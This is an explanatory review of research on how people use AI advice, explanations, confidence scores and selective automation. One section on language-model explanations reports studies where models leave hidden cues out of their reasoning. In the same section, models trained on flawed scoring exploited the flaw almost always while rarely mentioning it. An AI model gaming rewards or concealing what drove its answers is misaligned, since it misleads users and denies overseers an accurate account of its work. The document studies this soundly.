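Fok and Weld report that, in the three exceptions in the first row, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either people or the AI alone, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped.

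The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differ in more ways than how easily people can check the answers. The five successful tasks were mazes and various kinds of question answering, while in many of the others, people predicted incomes, prices or future crimes.

One of the five successes is also doubtful. It comes from a study of quiz questions. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that study among those in which people and AI together did not outperform the AI alone, and noted that it had not reported the AI's exact accuracy on the questions.

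Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes how the model reached its answer, matters less than whether people can check the answer. For example, a mathematician may guess a result and prove it later. The proof doesn't describe how she arrived at the result, but it lets others confirm it. By contrast, a list of all the weights in a large linear model describes the model exactly, but no clerk could use it to check a decision.

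This argument applies only to using advice in a particular case. An auditor checking whether a bank's model treats applicants fairly needs to know what the model really does, and an unfaithful explanation would mislead them.

### Clinicians and a biased model

An explanation that can't confirm an answer might still expose bad reasoning. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A physician who sees this has reason to doubt the diagnosis.

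Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations of this kind protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline. For some of the other patients, they received predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of an image.

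Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with a standard model and explanations. With the biased model, it was 11.3 points below, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. Still, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighting showed when a model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

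To catch the model's errors, clinicians had to notice the highlighted area, recognise that it was irrelevant, and decide to disregard the prediction. The study does not show which step failed. A lack of diagnostic skill is unlikely to be the main reason, because clinicians did better without AI than with the biased model. They assessed written cases in a survey instead of treating patients, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

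Fok and Weld give two reasons why it is hard to catch errors by judging an AI's reasoning. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, which lowers the chance that checking the explanation will reveal the error. It may also be right for a bad reason, which can lead people to reject a correct answer because of its explanation.

Later medical studies provide little evidence that image explanations add much to the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when it also highlighted parts of the image. The increase from adding highlights was not statistically significant.

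Studies can report a benefit from explanations without testing whether they help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was right, to keep the study short. When all the advice is right, an explanation that makes people follow advice more often looks just as good as one that helps them judge it. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

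### A higher score without better judgment

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, can separate these two effects. Its 240 participants had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers. They saw photographs, specifications and an asking price for each of 16 cars, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers. The language model GPT-5.1 gave advice on every car, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right for 12 of the 16.

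The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60. The first group saw only the model's overall advice. The second also saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. The third saw the overall advice with an explanation in ordinary language, and the fourth saw all three assessments with an explanation for each. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts of each outcome.

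| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The last column is the score mentioned earlier. Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points without the separate assessments and by 3.8 points with them. In a task with two possible answers, the score is the share of correct decisions. It can rise without better judgment, as a short calculation shows.

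Suppose an explanation makes people follow advice four percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. If three quarters of the advice is right, they gain 0.75 × 4 = 3 points from following more right advice and lose 0.25 × 4 = 1 point from following more wrong advice, so their score rises by 2 points. If half the advice were right, their score would not change, and if only a quarter were right, it would fall by 2 points.

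The actual results resemble this example. Averaged over both comparisons, explanations made people follow right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only four cars with wrong advice, so the experiment may have missed a slight improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The evidence for the overall gain is also modest, since the gain was significant in the planned one-sided test but borderline in a two-sided test.

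The group that saw the most information did best overall but was worst at rejecting wrong advice. Showing all the assessments and explanations instead of just the overall advice would lower accuracy for any model that was right less than about 47% of the time, assuming people's rates of following right and wrong advice stayed the same. Even the best group scored below the 75% that participants would have got by following the model every time without looking at the cars.

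The explanations may have failed to expose errors because they interpreted information participants already had, such as a car's condition or mileage. Comments on these details do not establish what the car is worth. A list of recent sale prices for similar cars would have been a better check, though the experiment did not test this.

Seeing the two separate assessments made people follow the advice more often only when the assessments agreed. In those cases, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8% without the assessments, but rejected wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Disagreement might be a useful warning in a real system, but the researchers didn't explain to participants what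 it meant or give them feedback they could learn from.

Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment shows that explanations can also make decisions take more effort. Participants took about six or seven seconds per item when they saw only the model's verdict, and between 10 and 13 seconds when it came with written reasons, highlighting or both. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Written reasons made people follow wrong verdicts more often, while highlighting had no clear effect.

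### What makes an error visible

An explanation can expose an error only if the information available at the time determines the correct answer. It cannot expose random errors. For example, if two loan applicants with identical files receive the same prediction but only one repays, the prediction is wrong for one of them, and an explanation could not have shown which.

Explanations are most promising for tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Fok and Weld compare mazes to a family of computer science problems with this property. For example, it can take a very long time to work out how to colour a large network with three colours so that no connected points share a colour. But anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

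Even in a maze, checking the AI's path can confirm that a route exists, if the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but it can't rule a route out. If the path crosses a wall, the AI has failed to support its answer, but there may still be another route. A person who rejects the advice has to search for one themselves.

What an explanation must contain depends on the question. If the task is to find the nearest of a maze's three exits, a path to one exit does not show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict, but have not tested, that such an explanation would not help much and that showing the shortest path to every exit would. The same problem arises when a mortgage adviser explains why one loan is cheap without giving the cost of the alternatives.

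Readers can therefore tell little about an explanation's usefulness from its format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm settles the question. A program that classifies a film review as positive may also highlight the sentences that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. But the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so a reader has to read the rest of the review to check the classification.

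People also need enough knowledge to recognise a mistake. Nearly everyone knows that a path through a maze can't cross a wall, but someone with no medical training can't tell whether a highlighted area of a scan matters. Mistakes in the explanation should appear mainly when the advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites one study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. If explanations of right answers contained as many inconsistencies, people who noticed them would reject good advice too.

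An explanation can help people catch errors even if checking still takes some effort. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would help, because it leaves only a short stretch to search. This is consistent with the rule, since an explanation only has to reduce the effort of checking enough to make the check worthwhile.

Even a very inaccurate aid can be useful when people can easily verify its advice. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. They receive advice that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. They accept the right advice and otherwise answer for themselves. Avery's expected accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both catch every error the aid makes, but Blake still gets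 45% of the images wrong because he often can't find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

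## Explanations written by language models

A chatbot writes the reasons for its answer the same way it writes the answer, by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. The reasons therefore tend to read well even when the answer is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that confident phrasing, citations and neat structure lead users to mistake polish for reliability.

A well-written reason may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Such a reason is unfaithful, even if it is true and the answer is right.

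### Reasons that leave out the cause

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (how understandable it seems to people) and its utility (how much it helps them achieve their goals). Suppose a loan program refuses an applicant because of her postcode but writes that she has missed two payments. If she has missed them, the explanation is true and plausible, and it may justify the refusal, but it isn't faithful because the program refused her for a different reason. A clerk who checks her payment record will confirm the missed payments but won't find out about the postcode.

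Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the text a language model writes to explain its output should not count as an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. The argument is strongest when the model gives its answer first, since the explanation then only has to fit that answer. Many models instead write out their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer, but it may omit other things that affected it too.

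In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations leave out factors that influenced their answers. They added a cue that should not have affected the answer, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. In one version, the prompt contained worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks, such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models argued for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

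Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran similar tests on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

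The Anthropic researchers also trained models on tasks where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but on most tasks their reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the percentages may not apply to the newer ones. The tests also detect only the influences that researchers plant, so a model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out other influences. A model that omits a hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. Researchers also have not settled how to measure faithfulness, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether the existing measures for chains of thought are reliable.

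Unfaithful reasoning also makes mistakes in the text harder to interpret. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examined cases in which models reached the right answer despite an error in their reasoning. The text corrected the error in some cases but not in others. Changes that made these corrections more common made right answers without a correction less common, and vice versa. A mistake in a chain of thought is therefore some reason to doubt the answer, but the answer may still be right.

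As Fok and Weld argued, people who can check an answer completely don't need to know how the model found it. But most readers check a few steps and trust the rest, partly because the model's explanation reads like a careful adviser's. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is inclined to refinance her mortgage. The chatbot may recommend refinancing because she favors it but justify the recommendation with an argument about interest rates. If she takes this argument as independent support for her view, she will become more confident without learning anything about whether she is right.

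### Confidence without accuracy

In most experiments, people see a model's answer and explanation together, so it is hard to tell which affected them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two by showing the answer first and the explanation afterward. In their first study, 27 people solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the system's answer. They could revise their own answer after each step.

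Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% on their own to 49.8% after they saw the system's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5 at first and 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. This increase was statistically significant but small, and part of it may have come from having another chance to think, since nobody went through the last step without an explanation.

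Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text doesn't make the answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), where people read a model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers.

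### Prose and probabilities

Cohen and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle to compare written explanations with probabilities. They divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI. The other four each saw an AI system's answer, either on its own or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the system gave to each of the eight options. Each participant was given ten puzzles, and the system was right on six of them.

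Participants recovered from a wrong answer by the system if they rejected it and found the right one. People with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong answers, and people with probabilities from 37.5%. With 20 people per condition seeing four wrong answers each, that is about 13 and 30 cases out of 80.

The evidence for this apparently large difference is weak. The test across all four groups with AI gave p = .055, so differences at least this large would arise in about one experiment in 18 even if the form of support had no effect. The groups also saw different systems, with written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probabilities from DCNet, a program designed for such puzzles. The systems made different mistakes on different sets of puzzles, and DCNet's may have been easier to spot.

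The four groups with AI also did not differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy, though all did much better than people working alone, who solved 24.6% of the puzzles. People with written explanations agreed with the AI's right answers more often than those with probabilities (84.2% compared with 75.8%), which made up for most of the errors they missed. Combining these figures with the recovery rates gives an accuracy of about 57% with written explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

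An earlier version of the paper argued that these results showed a "persuasion paradox", in which prose makes people more confident in an AI system and more reliant on it without improving their performance, and sometimes worsens it. It attributed the poor results with prose on the puzzles to the effort of translating sentences into shapes. The revised version drops the paradox and reports that no form of support did significantly better than the answer alone.

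The revision fits the data better. The first study shows that confidence can rise while accuracy doesn't, but neither puzzle study shows that written explanations made people less accurate. The translation idea is plausible and would explain why prose did better on verbal questions, but testing it would require having one system explain the same puzzles in both words and pictures.

### Sources and contradictions

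*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a chatbot's reply affect reliance. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply could include a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the internet.

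The table shows how often people's answers agreed with Theta's. The last column is the average of their accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
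| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When replies had an explanation but no sources, participants rated right and wrong answers as almost equally well justified, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

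Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But if a chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time, and rates of agreement stayed the same, people would reach more right answers with both explanations and sources than with sources alone. Most chatbots are probably right that often on everyday factual questions. Sources would still reduce the damage from their errors.

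Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. Most of those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer. They may also have been more careful to begin with, since participants chose whether to click.

Links can also persuade people who never open them. Some participants said they found answers with sources more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. Trusting answers for having sources did little harm in this experiment because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite other studies in which chatbots invented references or linked to pages that did not support their claims. A reader who doesn't click would find a fabricated link as reassuring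 as a real one.

Contradictions in explanations also helped some participants reject wrong answers. Theta's wrong reply about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader who hadn't known either figure could still work out that Brazil has only about half the total. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

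This comparison rests on only three explanations that happened to contradict themselves, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject right answers. More than two thirds of participants still agreed with a self-contradictory reply, though the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions.

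Follow-up questions didn't help much in an earlier, smaller study of 16 people by Kim and colleagues. Participants answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again and could ask it to explain step by step, give sources or say why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, although a model can just as easily repeat a mistake.

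### Evidence on the same screen

People may ignore sources mainly because following a link takes effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's advice. Their 208 participants checked eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict of true or false, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open with a click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

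One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the model's certainty. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts. On average, participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

Participants opened far more of the evidence than Kim and colleagues' participants did, and all but three opened at least some. They also reported using it in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. Written explanations partly replaced reading the evidence, as 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them. Opening fewer documents may have been a sensible way to save time, since the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant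 passages and people with explanations didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

The results are encouraging, but they don't show that evidence prevents overreliance, because every participant had access to it. Participants could also leave the question open by choosing to do more research, which may have made wrong verdicts easier to reject. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who doubted Theta's answer had to choose the opposite one.

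People who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. The correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.29), but they suggest that the people who most need to check the evidence may be the ones most satisfied with the model's summary of it.

### Stated certainty

A model's stated certainty helps readers only if it tends to be higher when the answer is right. Warren and colleagues chose the claims in their experiment so that the model was right equally often whether it gave a high or low certainty percentage. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. A high percentage influenced them much as a confident tone might, even though it was uninformative.

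The confidence levels that chatbots report can be just as uninformative. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* compared models' reported confidence with whether their answers were right. ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate, at 78.8% after an adjustment for guessing, but the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. A physician could have relied on the model's overall record but could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

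*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that most models were overconfident on trivia questions, although Claude Sonnet was underconfident. The models' confidence was not an especially good guide to which of their answers were right, but people judging their own answers to similar questions did little better than chance. So a reader who distrusts a model's stated confidence and relies on instinct instead may be no better off.

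The probabilities a model computes while producing an answer can be more informative than a confidence figure it writes when asked. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the wording of explanations could convey this information to readers. They varied how certain the explanations sounded, then selected those whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. With the matched explanations, people's confidence came closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was strong in two of three experiments and moderate in the third.

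This approach relies on probabilities that track accuracy and on a developer who bases the wording on them. A chatbot that writes "I'm fairly sure" only because people often write it in similar places gives readers no information about how likely the answer is to be correct. If it hedges every answer equally, readers may trust it less in general without learning which answers to doubt.

### When the argument can be checked

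Most features that make a written answer persuasive are as easy to produce for a wrong answer as for a right one. These include length, a confident tone, and reasons or links that nobody checks. Readers can judge an answer better from features that tend to change when it is wrong, such as a source that fails to support it, figures that contradict it, or a probability that falls when the model is likely to be mistaken. A written argument can also help readers judge an answer if they can follow it and recognise a bad step.

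Cohen and colleagues found the clearest example in their last study, which used questions from the American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups, and each group answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The advice was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
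| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's own explanations made people both more likely to agree with right advice and more likely to recover from wrong advice. People who read them were significantly more accurate than every other group, and the only group to do better than the model alone. The probabilities didn't help, perhaps because the model often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right, as the earlier version of the paper notes.

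These questions suit written explanations because they are about arguments. Someone may struggle to find the hidden assumption in a passage but recognise it once another person points it out. The researchers also asked the model for a sentence or two on every option, not just the one it favoured. If participants could read all of these, the explanations could help them find the right answer as well as reject a wrong one.

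The study needs to be repeated because each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for recovery and for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error, so the evidence on recovery is especially uncertain. Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit on the same kind of question, but they used arguments written by people. Cohen and colleagues reused those arguments as their expert explanations, which did worse than the model's own explanations.

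The benefit, if it is real, may be limited to questions like these, which contain everything needed to answer them, so an attentive reader can check each claim against the passage. Even on these questions, people who read the model's explanations failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers.

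## Ways to improve how advice is used

Besides explaining advice, designers can change when it arrives, what form it takes and which cases people see. These remedies address different causes of misuse. For example, slowing people down may help those who copy advice without thinking, but not those who think hard and overrate their own judgment.

### Answering first, or waiting

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or an enforced pause, that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision and is meant to reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations,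 but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion at once. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
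| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

With the forcing designs, people followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time, down from 64%. They still did much worse on those meals than people without AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy on meals with correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is rough, but it suggests saving these designs for cases where the AI is wrong fairly often or errors are especially harmful.

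Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. The claim relies mainly on correlations showing that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. They may have disliked the AI because they had noticed its mistakes, not because the design made them think.

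The experiment also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. Both groups got better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy it and from 9% to 26% for those who don't. But when the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly.

These results fit Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the rearrest study, in which answering first did not help people choose when to rely on the aid.

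### Showing confidence case by case

People can use a confidence score for each case to decide which answers to doubt. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half of them also read how often the model was right about similar people, for example "8 times out of 10".

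People who saw these figures used the model more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. Without the figures, people used it about equally often at every confidence level. The figures had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

People who saw the model's confidence scores were still not significantly more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and people were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. Relying on their own judgment when the model's confidence was low therefore did not help. When its confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more rarely changed their answers.

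Confidence scores should help more when the person and the model make mistakes on different cases. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by telling some participants a fact the model lacked, the marital status of the person in each case, but this made no significant difference. Each version of the task had only nine participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In a follow-up, nine people saw explanations instead of confidence scores and showed no sign of using the model more selectively, but that experiment was also small enough to have missed a modest gain.

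The confidence scores also have to match how often the model is right. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's scores did. When language models are asked how confident they are, their answers often don't match their accuracy, as happened with the neurology questions.

### Evidence for and against

A recommendation may fix people's attention on one answer before they have considered others. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates this by comparing two hypothetical friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision aids are like Bluster and should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

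A typical decision aid might show a physician the diagnosis "pneumonia" and a list of findings that support it. With evaluative AI, she could propose heart failure, see the findings for and against it, and then do the same for pneumonia. Miller argues that this matches how experts work, because they use intuition to produce a few likely hypotheses and then look for evidence that would distinguish between them. Evaluative AI also gives no recommendation that people might copy or reject.

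One way to measure such evidence is the weight of evidence, which for a single finding is

log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia have a certain finding, compared with 20% of other patients. The ratio is 3, so its logarithm is positive and the finding supports pneumonia. A second finding that occurs in 10% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of others has a ratio of 1/4 and counts against it. If the two findings are independent, they multiply the odds of pneumonia by 3/4. The physician can see that the case is finely balanced, which a diagnosis of "pneumonia" alone would not show.

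Miller's paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it. He mentions that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but people may admire Prudence and still want a quick answer at work. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with an aid based on the weight of evidence. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied on the aid less than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They underrelied slightly more than people who received a recommendation. The result is promising, though Miller, who proposed the idea, also co-wrote the study.

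*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort to use and that people may prefer simple recommendations. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A clerk with 40 loan files to review probably doesn't have that time. The evidence comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so if the model has learned a false link between a finding and a disease, it will present that link as evidence. A physician who never thinks of the right disease may also never ask about it, unless the aid suggests possibilities too.

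### Letting people adjust the output

The remedies so far are mostly for people who follow advice too readily. Letting people modify an algorithm's forecasts is a remedy for algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported three studies in which participants were paid for accuracy and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the changes were severely restricted, and they made better forecasts as a result.

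If people can change an algorithm's forecasts only slightly, they can't lose much of its accuracy. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts of exam scores are off by 15 points on average, and a person's by 20. If the person may change each forecast by at most 2 points, the average error can't exceed 17, even if every change is in the wrong direction. A person who would otherwise have rejected the algorithm gains at least 3 points of accuracy.

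This remedy works by getting people to accept the algorithm, so it would also make them more likely to accept a bad one. A limit of 2 points also stops people from correcting a forecast that is 40 points off because of a typing error in the student's file. A designer could let people make larger changes if they give a reason, though the three studies do not show how well people would use such an exception.

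### Practice with feedback

Finding out after each decision who was right may not be enough to teach people when to trust an aid. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, everyone practised on 20 cases, learning the right answer and the model's answer each time, and then received feedback on 40 more. Those who didn't see confidence scores still used the model about equally often whether it was likely to be right or not.

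Payment and feedback together helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. Feedback may be more useful for reasoning puzzles like theirs than for predictions about people's incomes. Someone who learns that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle does not cost 10 cents can work out what went wrong and watch for the same mistake. Learning that a particular manager earned less than $50,000 shows that the model was wrong, but not why.

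A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but it could train clerks on old loans with known outcomes. It would have to choose those loans carefully, because showing clerks too many of the program's mistakes could lead them to distrust all its advice, and showing them hardly any could lead them to stop checking it.

### Letting the aid decide some cases

All these remedies assume that a person should consider every case. Under selective automation, the aid decides some cases itself and leaves the rest to people, with or without advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used a fact-checking experiment to work out which cases to automate.

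Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the internet and earned 35 cents for each right answer. GPT-4o, which had no internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true.

If the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, copying its verdict is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with *V*(*x*), the probability that people are right after seeing the same *x*. The AI should decide if its verdict is more likely to be right than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide otherwise. A designer can apply this rule without knowing what people were thinking, because it depends only on how often they are right at each *x*.

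In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's estimate for every one. The table shows three points on the resulting curve.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of copying the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The best policy was therefore to automate statements for which the AI's estimates were below 33% or above 69%, and leave the rest to people. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tested this policy and several alternatives. For automated statements, the researchers calculated accuracy from the AI's probabilities.

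| Who decides | Right overall |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI, for every statement | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

With AI advice on every statement, people were more accurate than they were alone, but no more accurate than the AI and 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best policy, selective automation. The main reason was that they overruled confident AI estimates that were usually right. Selective automation also cut the average human time per statement to 20 seconds, from about 45 seconds when people judged every statement.

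Participants' main mistake was to overrate their own information. When they said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time, even though they learned the right answer after every judgment. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Radiologists in an earlier study gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. A campaign to build trust in the AI might therefore have helped the radiologists but not the fact-checkers.

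Advice can also do harm by reducing effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, though this only modestly affected their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, in which reduced effort did enough harm that people made better decisions with a less precise AI.

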